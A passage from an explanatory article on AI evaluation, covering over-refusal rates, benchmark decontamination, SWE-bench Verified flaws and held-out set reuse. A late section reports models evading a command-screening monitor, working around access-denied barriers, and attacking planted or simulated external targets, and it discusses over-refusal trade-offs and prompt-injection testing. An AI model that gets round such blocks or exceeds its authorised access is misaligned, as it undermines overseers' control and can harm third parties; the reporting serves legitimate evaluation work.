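| UpSafe | 60.19% | 9.70% | 30.11% | 39.81% |

UpSafe beats ordinary fine-tuning by almost ten points when only full refusals are counted, but by only one point when partial refusals are counted too, which is less than the standard error of either rate. So UpSafe mostly turned full refusals into partial ones, and whether that helped users depends on what the partial refusals contained. The median partial refusal was 2,227 characters long, much closer to a full answer (2,787) than to a full refusal (48), but a long reply can still leave out what the user asked for.

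Partial refusals cause the opposite problem when the request is harmful. A keyword matcher would have passed Claude Fable 5.1's partial refusals about illegal drugs, but Anthropic's graders counted them as failures.

### Why the two error rates belong on one plot

Cui and colleagues plotted each model with over-refusal on the horizontal axis and refusal of harmful prompts on the vertical one. The best position is the top left, but most of the 32 models lay along a band from bottom left to top right. Models that refused more harmful prompts generally did so by refusing more prompts of every kind. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in exactly the same order.

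Between the first and last tested versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals on Hard-1K fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of harmful prompts. Anthropic reports the opposite change in its coding product, where Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more.

The tradeoff between answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones differs from model to model. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt that asked for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. For Mistral's large model, the same change raised the refusal rate by about 20 points on harmful prompts and only 10 on harmless ones.

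The same kind of plot can compare Fable 5.1 and three other Claude models, using Anthropic's figures for each model's over-refusal rate and the share of harmful requests it answered harmlessly.

| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
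| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

The claude.ai system prompt raises Fable 5.1's safety score by almost five points and its over-refusal rate by a third of a point. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scores more than two points lower on safety than Fable 5, and it could barely improve on over-refusal because Fable 5's rate was already close to zero. On claude.ai, the two models are equally safe, but Fable 5.1 refuses fewer harmless requests (0.34% ± 0.06 against 0.59% ± 0.08). It therefore seems better there at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

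The near-zero rates suggest that few of Anthropic's harmless prompts are hard for current models, so these figures aren't comparable with results on Hard-1K. An observed 0% also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

A single point also can't show what a model would do at a different level of caution. Sun and colleagues gave UpSafe a setting that adjusts its caution without retraining, which produces a curve. If one model's curve lies entirely above another's, the first model is better at any level of caution. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how cautious the developer wants the model to be.

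Users of a finished product may meet more refusals than any of these rates suggest, because Anthropic measured the models without the separate classifiers that screen requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some subjects are affected much more than others. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic later tested the classifiers on real sessions that a grading model had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

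### How many refusals are mistakes?

Suppose that a model receives a million requests with the following mix and refusal rates.

| Kind of request | Number | Refusal rate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5,000 | 98% | 4,900 |
| Hard negative | 19,900 | 20% | 3,980 |
| Ordinary | 975,100 | 0.01% | 98 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 8,978 |

The model wrongly refuses 3,980 + 98 = 4,078 requests. That is 45% of all its refusals, but only 0.4% of the 995,000 harmless requests. A company could truthfully publish either figure. A typical user would rarely see a wrongful refusal, while a reviewer reading only refused conversations would find that 45% of the refusals were mistakes.

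Hard negatives make up only 2% of the harmless requests but 98% of the mistaken refusals, so a random sample is a poor test of over-refusal. A thousand random harmless requests would include about 20 hard negatives and produce about four refusals, which is too few to compare two models. A thousand hard negatives would produce about 200 refusals.

With the same numbers, a stricter version that refused 99% of harmful requests and 25% of hard negatives would stop 50 more harmful requests and turn away 995 more harmless ones, about 20 for each additional harmful request stopped. That trade-off might be worthwhile for requests about nerve agents but not for requests about lock-picking. Röttger and colleagues think some over-refusal is acceptable if it makes a model much safer, because over-refusal doesn't obviously cause harm itself. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of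 Alignment*, disagree when it comes to people in distress, arguing that a blanket refusal can push someone who asks about self-harm towards a less careful service.

### Who decides that a request is harmless?

All of these rates assume that each prompt has a correct label, but people can disagree about how to label borderline prompts. OR-Bench labels a question about legally bringing prohibited items into a secure area for a demonstration as safe, but a cautious company might prefer that its model decline it. The right label can also depend on local law and custom. Growing a cannabis plant at home is legal for adults in most of Canada but a serious crime in Singapore.

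The choice of judges can also affect the results. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but dropped it because it was too conservative and agreed less with the others. Claude 3 models had some of the highest over-refusal rates on the benchmark. Part of the reason may be that they have a stricter idea of what is harmful, which the labelling excluded. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three judges and still refused 88% of Hard-1K, including many prompts it had probably voted safe.

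Companies sometimes knowingly accept mistaken refusals. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5.1 allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often need it. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the people it blocks have innocent reasons for searching. Blocking them is correct under its policy, but an outside tester could reasonably record it as over-refusal.

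One remedy is to label each prompt separately for each policy or country, then calculate an over-refusal rate for each set of labels. If model A beats model B under every set, the disagreement about labels doesn't affect which model ranks higher. If the order changes, the two models differ at least partly in policy, and a company has to choose a policy before it can say which model is better.

A team can also use graded labels, which record the share of reviewers who would answer a prompt. Suppose that 60% of reviewers would answer each of 100 borderline prompts. With majority labels, a model that answers them all makes no errors and one that refuses them all makes 100. With graded labels, each answer counts as 0.4 of an error and each refusal as 0.6, so the totals are 40 and 60. The gap falls from 100 to 20, which better reflects how divided the reviewers were. Some of the disagreement may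 still come from careless reading or missing expertise, so the team needs to know why the reviewers disagreed.

Evaluators can grade the answers too. Cui and colleagues call refusal a "false binary", because a model can decline the dangerous part of a request and still be useful. Hashemzadeh and colleagues check whether each answer is safe, then score the safe ones from 1 to 10 for how informative they are. They trained one model only on refusals, and then on a small set of safe and informative answers. It still refused almost everything and scored about 5. On a borderline prompt, a safe answer that explains the law and the risks would score well above that, even if reviewers disagreed about whether the model should have refused.

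## How are test prompts kept out of the training data?

A correctly labelled test prompt still gives a misleading score if the model has trained on it. Public benchmarks leak when people copy them onto web pages that developers later collect. A company's private prompts are more likely to leak inside the company. For example, an engineer who sees a failed test prompt may write a near-copy as a training example, or two teams may draw on the same store of customer conversations, one for training and the other for testing. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, notes that developers use benchmark scores to choose between snapshots of a model, so a contaminated test can lead them to pick a worse one.

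### Why a random split leaks

The simplest way to make a test set is to set aside a random fifth of the prompts and train on the rest. This works if the prompts are unrelated, but often they aren't. One customer sends the same kind of request many times, or a script fills one template with the names of different drugs. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates, ten from each, and 200 random prompts go into the test set. For any test prompt, the chance that the other nine prompts from its template are all in the test set too is less than one in two million. Practically every test prompt therefore shares a template with at least one training prompt. Even if each template produced only two prompts, about 80% of the test prompts would have their counterpart in the training data.

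The remedy is to assign whole families of prompts to either the training set or the test set. In this example, the team would put 20 whole templates in the test set and train on the other 80. The InstructGPT team split its data by customer in the same way. Both prompts in a minimal pair should also go in the same set, because a model trained on the question about a sister's email account has seen nearly all of the question about one's own. The score becomes less precise, because the test now covers only 20 templates.

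A prompt can belong to several families at once. The team can link any two prompts that share a user, a template or a source document, and put each cluster of linked prompts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If one popular template links thousands of users into a single cluster, the team may have to leave prompts that use that template out of the test set.

It is easy to overlook that training data and test questions can come from the same source documents. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on biomedical articles and abstracts, some of which also supply the answers to BioASQ, a set of biomedical test questions. Questions from medical licensing exams have no such connection to the articles. A team can use catalogue numbers to exclude the source articles from training, including those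 that word the answer differently from the test.

Developers can also split by date, training on older material and testing on newer. This resembles real use, because a released model always receives requests written after its training. The cut-off has to apply to every stage of training, including pretraining. Even then, a new prompt may repeat a puzzle that has been on the web for years. Templates also stay in use after the cut-off, so it is safest to split by both group and date.

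### Reserved attackers

Prompts from one attacker model also form a family. The fixed adversarial sets for GPT-6 Astra cover biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. Half of each set came from an attacker model reserved for testing, so that OpenAI could test how far GPT-6 Astra's robustness generalised.

This design lets a team compare the two halves. Suppose a new model refuses 99% of the familiar attacker's prompts and 91% of the reserved attacker's. The combined score of 95% hides this eight-point gap. The model may have learned to recognise the familiar attacker's habits, or the reserved attacker may write more effective prompts. To find out which, the team can test an older model that trained against neither attacker. If the older model shows the same gap, the gap comes from the attackers' prompts.

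The attackers in OpenAI's multi-turn tests were also new to Astra, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection were less independent because they relied on GPT-Red, which OpenAI had also used in training. Robustness to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but some of that gain may come from familiarity with GPT-Red. OpenAI also ran tests with Gray Swan, an outside company.

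Reserving an attacker for testing helps only to the extent that it differs from the attackers used in training. Two attackers built on the same model, or given the same list of techniques, will probably write similar prompts.

### A decontamination pipeline, step by step

Carefully splitting prompts between the training and test sets works when the team knows where the prompts came from. Otherwise, the team has to search the training data for test material and remove it, which developers call decontamination. NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5 combines several decontamination methods.

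The program first normalises the text so that trivial differences don't hide a match. It typically converts it to lower case, drops punctuation and standardises characters. NVIDIA also reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips wording that recurs throughout a dataset. The developers of *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic model, merge alternative spellings of the same letters. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a paper on computer-checked proofs, describes deleting comments and replacing theorem names so that a renamed theorem still matches.

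Next, the program cuts each test prompt into overlapping sequences of *n* words, called n-grams, and stores them in an index. It then goes through the training data and looks up the sequences it finds there. The overlap for a given training document is

overlap = (test prompt's n-grams found in the document) / (all n-grams in the test prompt)

The denominator counts only the test prompt's sequences because, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains, a test item may sit inside a much longer document whose unrelated text would dilute the match. For example, a 20-word prompt copied into a 2,000-word page is only 1% of the page, but its overlap is 100%.

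To find paraphrases, NVIDIA's pipeline uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The pipeline divides both the training sample and the test question into overlapping windows of 512 bytes (roughly 80 to 100 English words) and takes the highest similarity between a window from the sample and a window from the question. It shortlists the best-matching samples for each question and sends a sample to the next step if its similarity is at least 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, or its word overlap is at least 0.5.

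The language model Claude Opus 4.6 then classifies each shortlisted pair. It can label the training sample a direct copy, a paraphrase, a case of answer leakage (solving the training problem gives the test answer) or a case of method leakage (the same solution works with different details). The other two labels are harmless and cover pairs that share a style or topic and pairs with no real connection. The model also rates severity from 0 to 4, and NVIDIA removes samples that have one of the first four labels and a severity of at least 3. Only about 3% of the shortlisted pairs were that severe, so removing the whole shortlist would have discarded mostly acceptable samples.

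A team that tests refusals would have to define method leakage more narrowly. Safety training is supposed to teach a model how to handle a type of request, and a strict judge could flag every example that does this as leakage. The team might remove training examples that share both a test prompt's situation and its decisive detail, but keep those that only apply the same policy.

Finally, the program removes the contaminated material, preferably along with the surrounding text. *daVinci-Prover* describes removing the whole example that contained a match, every piece cut from it, and every duplicate. Otherwise, the program might remove a question but leave its answer in the next piece.

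### What does string matching miss?

An invented test prompt of 20 words reads, "My neighbour gave me two of her sleeping tablets. Is it safe to take one after a glass of wine?" It contains 8 sequences of 13 consecutive words (20 − 13 + 1) and 13 sequences of 8 (20 − 8 + 1). In this example, the training data contains one of three versions of the prompt. One of the three is a paraphrase: "I had some wine with dinner. Can I still have a sleeping pill that the woman next door lent me?"

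| Version in the training data | 13-word overlap | 8-word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 8/8 = 100% | 13/13 = 100% |
| Copy with "pills" instead of "tablets" | 0/8 = 0% | 5/13 = 38% |
| Paraphrase | 0/8 = 0% | 0/13 = 0% |

Changing the single word "tablets" removes all the 13-word matches, because every 13-word sequence in this prompt includes it. The paraphrase shares no two consecutive words with the original, but a model trained on a good answer to one would have a good answer to the other.

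A search for shared eight-word sequences misses very short prompts even when the training data contains an exact copy. "How do I shoot a wedding indoors?" has only seven words, so it contains no such sequence. Many hard negatives are about this long, including XSTest's questions, and a team has to match the whole prompt or rely on embeddings to find them.

To measure how much each method finds, NVIDIA altered the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways, from changing letters to translating the text, and mixed them with 12,763 unaltered questions from similar benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, word overlap alone found 26.3% of the altered questions, embeddings 61.2% and the judge 87.5%. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, embeddings found 47.4% and the judge 79.1%. The judge wrongly flagged only one of the unaltered questions.

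Together, the three methods caught 97.2% of paraphrases on Terminal-Bench and 93.2% on GPQA Diamond. They caught a smaller share of translations, 94.7% and 79.4% respectively. These figures may overstate the pipeline's performance on real data, because the judge checks only shortlisted pairs, and a leaked question that misses the shortlist stays in the training data.

### Three pipelines compared

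NVIDIA's pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. Of these, 14,793 were examples for the model to imitate and 5,878 were tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a score. The removed samples matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of those checked, in 22 of 30 benchmarks.

A tiny share of the training data can therefore affect a large share of a test. The matches covered a quarter of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and about 15% of IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions. If a model could solve 80% of a test without leakage, and leakage let it solve every question in a contaminated quarter, it would score 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 100% = 85%.

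*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a search based only on matching text. The team used decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, and lengthened the sequences it looks for from 5 to 8 tokens (words or pieces of words). When decon finds a shared sequence, it extends the match token by token and gives rare sequences more weight. Short test items have to match more closely than long ones. The team removed 88,625 whole documents that scored at least 0.85, which contained 197,149 matches. Two related knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the matches.

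The search found no copies of GPQA Diamond, but it can't detect paraphrases or translations, so the training data may still contain some. The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests these models on the other benchmarks should check for contamination first.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes decon, which the Allen Institute developed for its own models. To save time, decon samples sequences at regular intervals instead of looking up every one. It scores a test item's question, answer and any accompanying passage separately. The question counts most, but a matching answer or passage can support a weak match when the question is short or edited. The institute concentrated on mid-training, a late stage that uses more selective data, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training.

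| | Main data searched | Text sequences | Search for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Post-training | 8 and 13 words | Embeddings and a judge |
| *K2-Horizon* | All training data | 8 tokens | None |
| *Olmo 3* | Mid-training | 5 tokens by default | None |

The removal counts don't show which company had the cleanest data. NVIDIA counted post-training samples, the K2-Horizon team mostly counted pre-training documents, and the two teams checked different benchmarks. A higher count can also mean a more thorough search.

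### Choosing a threshold

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of training data, concludes that no single rule suits every test. Treating 20% overlap as contamination might produce many false alarms, while an 80% threshold might miss real cases. The developers of Beam chose a threshold of 30% overlap in 13-token sequences after measuring both kinds of error in trials.

A percentage threshold is hard to interpret without the sequence length. If both methods in the worked example used a 30% threshold, the eight-word search would flag the version with "pills" and the 13-word search would miss it. Language also matters when sequences are counted in tokens. *Jais 3* compares a general-purpose tokeniser, which splits an average Arabic word into 4.17 tokens, with the model's own, which uses 1.86. Eight tokens cover more than four Arabic words with the model's own tokeniser but fewer than two with the general-purpose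 one, so a setting that works in English could match everyday Arabic phrases.

Some long matches are common text rather than leaked test prompts. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of exempt 13-word sequences, many of them stock answer choices such as "i only" and "ii and iii". The Jais team found Quranic verses and standard instructions in both benchmarks and training data. One item matched 11,485 documents. The team excluded such cases by hand before removing anything.

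In a large dataset, removing an innocent document usually does less harm than keeping a leaked test question, so a low similarity threshold makes sense. But in a small safety dataset, a threshold low enough to catch edited copies of test prompts may also remove harmful prompts that closely resemble hard negatives, which teach the model to tell the two apart. One way to choose a threshold is to plant altered copies of test prompts in the training data, count how many the search finds at each threshold, and read a sample of the documents that score just above and below it.

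Overlap also doesn't prove that a score is inflated. On BoolQ and SQuAD, two reading tests that the *DataComp-LM* search marked as highly contaminated, the model did slightly better on the questions without a match.

### A model trained on reworded test questions

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. Its training data included QA-base, which was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Shortly afterwards, outsiders who read the published data found reworded questions from GPQA's test set, in English and in German translation. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* and explained the cause. GPQA has no training portion, but its only file carries the default label "train", and the consortium's program selected data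 by label. The same mistake had let in three other benchmarks, which the consortium did not use in its evaluation.

The contamination had not been apparent from the scores. During the later part of training, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. That gain of 11.1 points looked ordinary beside gains of 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Droste and colleagues point out that a small amount of reworded test material can raise a score so slowly that the curve looks like real learning.

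The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared. It now checks each dataset against a list of permitted portions and searches the final training data for n-gram overlap. The list addresses the cause directly, while the n-gram search alone would probably have missed many of the reworded and translated questions.

Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the participating institutes, argues in The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) that the incident supports openness, because outsiders could find the problem only in public data. That is a fair point, although the consortium could have found the problem too. If a company keeps its training data secret, its customers have to look for evidence of overlap in the model's behaviour. Sometimes researchers disclose the overlap themselves, as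 Lu and colleagues did for XSTest.

### Looking for contamination in the model

The most direct way to check whether a model trained on a test item is to give it part of the item and ask for the rest. If it reproduces a long, unpredictable passage word for word, it has almost certainly seen that passage in training. This doesn't show whether the passage came from the benchmark or from the page the benchmark copied, or how much it raised the score. Failure to reproduce the passage is only weak evidence that the model never saw it, since a model can benefit from text it can't repeat exactly.

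Testers can also compare old prompts with new ones of the same kind. Suppose that a model passes 90% of 500 old prompts and 84% of 500 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 500) = 0.021

The six-point gap is 2.8 times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new prompts may be harder. Testing an older model whose training ended before anyone wrote either set can help show whether they are. If it scores 80% on the old prompts and 79% on the new ones, difficulty explains about one point of the gap and contamination could explain the other five.

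Rewording the old prompts keeps their difficulty closer to the original. If the new wording is equally clear, a large drop in score suggests that the model relied on remembered wording. A small drop is weaker evidence that the prompts stayed out of the training data, because a model trained on paraphrases, as Soofi S was, may do well on both versions.

A benchmark's publisher can put a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, often called a canary string, in every copy of the files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. Outsiders can also use the string to test whether a finished model was trained on the benchmark, if they can see the probabilities the model assigns to text. The publisher generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one with the benchmark and keeps the other 999 secret. A model that was not trained on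 the benchmark has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the published string the highest probability.

Even then, the model may have seen the marker on a page that discussed it without quoting any questions. The opposite error, missing questions that the model did see, is more likely because people often omit the marker when they copy questions to another site, and paraphrases don't include it.

### SWE-bench Verified

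SWE-bench measures how well models repair real software, using problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and its solution has to pass tests that it can't see. Some tests check the repair, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

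By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

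In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

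OpenAI chose these problems because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. It still amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

A model that has memorized the original repair can pass tests that require details missing from the problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software being repaired, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

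To look for more leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away the solution. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the description and the fix when given only the problem's identifier. This shows that each model had been trained on some of the material, but not how much that raised its score.

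OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had found fewer and milder signs of leakage there, and no model had reproduced a complete repair from memory. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise could come from better models, leakage or both.

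Models that can use tools may also find a solution during the test itself. When NVIDIA compared coding tools on SWE-bench Pro, it deleted each project's change history and told the model not to look for help online.

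## How long does a held-out set stay trustworthy?

A held-out set can become less trustworthy even if none of its prompts enters the training data. Training produces many snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and a team has to choose among them. If it picks the one that scores best on the held-out set, it favours a checkpoint that happens to suit those prompts. It then keeps the training recipes that scored well and drops the others. After enough of these choices, the model fits the quirks of that test, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

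### How much does choosing the best checkpoint inflate its score?

Suppose a team has 50 checkpoints that would each pass 92.2% of an unlimited supply of prompts. It tests them all on 1,000 prompts, so each score has a standard error σ of 0.85 points. About half the checkpoints score above 92.2% by luck, and the team picks the luckiest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner of *k* checkpoints should score too high by

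σ × *m*<sub>k</sub>, where *m*<sub>k</sub> = ∫ *z* · *k* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*k* − 1) d*z*

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(*z*)^(*k* − 1) is the chance that the other *k* − 1 errors all fall below *z*. The factor *k* appears because any of the checkpoints could rank first.

| Checkpoints compared | Expected excess in standard errors | Expected excess in points |
|---|---|---|
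| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.8 |

The best of the 50 should therefore score about 94.1%, although it is no better than the rest. The gap between that score and its true accuracy is larger than the candidate's 1.6-point lead over the baseline in the first worked example.

The actual inflation is usually smaller because the checkpoints answer the same prompts and so share much of their noise. Unusually easy prompts, for example, raise every score. Only noise that differs between checkpoints affects which one scores highest. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two checkpoints' scores, the expected inflation from choosing the highest scorer is σ × √(1 − ρ) × *m*<sub>k</sub>. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it from 1.9 points to about 0.9.

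Checkpoints also differ in quality. If their true pass rates vary as much as independent noise does, the top scorer should be about 2.7 points above the average, and half of that lead is real. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, but the team needs new prompts to measure how good it is.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

A test score can become even more misleading when a team combines many small changes that each looked good on that test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* with simulated data whose labels were coin flips, so no method could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. They combined 500 attributes that happened to match the labels in both the training data and the holdout, and the resulting predictor scored about 63% on the holdout.

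Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which the analyst queries instead of using the holdout directly. For each question, it calculates the answer on both the training data and the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold. The noise limits the influence of any single item, so the analyst can't gradually learn the holdout's chance patterns. On the coin-flip data, Thresholdout reported an accuracy close to 50%.

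With this method, the number of questions a holdout can be used to answer grows exponentially with its size, as long as few of them draw on the budget. A safety team could use its development set as the training data, though the added noise would reduce precision, which is already limited with a set of 1,000 prompts.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard for competitions in which people submit entries repeatedly to see their scores. The leaderboard displays a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set step, and it rounds the score to that step. With steps of one point and a best score of 92%, an entry that scores 92.7% leaves the display unchanged, and one that scores 93.4% moves it to 93%. This hides small gains that come from luck, so entrants can't build on them. But it also hides declines, and a safety team needs to know when its latest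 model has become worse at something.

### How much overfitting happens in practice?

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and gains on the old test came with slightly larger gains on the new one. This suggests that years of reuse did not cause the drop, because reuse should have made the newest models lose the most.

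In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how photographs were selected for the rebuilt test set. After they corrected for it, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest that reuse did so little harm because image models make many of the same mistakes and therefore share much of their noise.

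The evidence for language models is more mixed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a new set of about 1,200 problems written by people to match the popular GSM8k test. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to lose more points, which suggests that leaked questions were part of the cause, though GSM1k can't separate leakage from adaptation.

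The clearest case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies could test private variants there and publish only the best result. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) says Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 this way.

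The highest-rated of 27 equally good variants should have a rating about two standard errors too high. If each rating had a standard error of 8 points, that would be 16 points, equivalent to winning 52.3% of votes against an equally good model. This small advantage could move a model up several places where the leading models are close together.

The Arena's maintainers replied that all providers may test variants, and that a variant can come first because voters prefer it. That is a fair objection to treating every winner's lead as luck, but Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model and received different ratings, so luck must explain some of the differences in rating. New votes after release gradually correct a lucky rating, but they don't correct for a model tuned to voters' tastes. In April 2025, an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second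 on the Arena, while the version Meta released ranked 32nd.

### Assurance sets

Companies can also limit adaptation by dividing the tests between teams. The training team uses its development set as often as it likes and accepts that this will inflate the scores. Another team keeps an assurance set, runs it at important stages, and reports only broad findings, such as a decline on medical questions. Google describes this arrangement for Gemini 2.5. Staff outside the development team ran the assurance tests to inform release decisions and passed on high-level findings, but withheld the prompts to prevent overfitting.

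Each use of a held-out set makes its results less trustworthy, even if the training team sees only a pass or fail. Suppose the pass mark is 94% and every candidate's true rate is 92.2%. With a standard error of 0.85 points, each candidate has a 1.7% chance of passing by luck. If the team submits 50 candidates and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.983^50 = 58%. Correlated errors would change this figure, but the assurance team should still count its runs and report the number with the result. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons assume the tests were fixed in advance, but here each new candidate depends on earlier results.

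### Tests built after training

A test written after training can't have guided that training. OpenAI built two of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests this way. In one, a second model that screens commands has just blocked an action, and the tested model should stop or find a safer alternative. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and Astra never did. In the other, the model encounters a barrier, such as an access-denied error, while doing office work. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

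The training may still have covered similar situations. OpenAI developed a third test after its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while working on difficult cybersecurity problems. The test uses problems of the same kind, with tempting targets planted outside the assigned task. Sol mounted substantial attacks on these targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had not built training exercises to match this test, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services.

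The UK AI Security Institute, which is outside the company, got a less reassuring result when it simulated hard cybersecurity challenges in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour in a real one could differ. Still, the results show that its perfect score on OpenAI's planted targets didn't carry over to every similar test.

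### A double-blind test

Outside evaluators have another problem, because the company gets a copy of any prompts they send through its ordinary interface. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that effective testing has to protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's. Evaluators could run the model themselves if they had its weights, the numbers that training produces, but companies guard those closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no company that has handed over a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

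Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a way around this for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* on August 27, 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed those prompts before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model on its own prompts, designed to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated both tests.

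The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt what is in memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure of seven steps:

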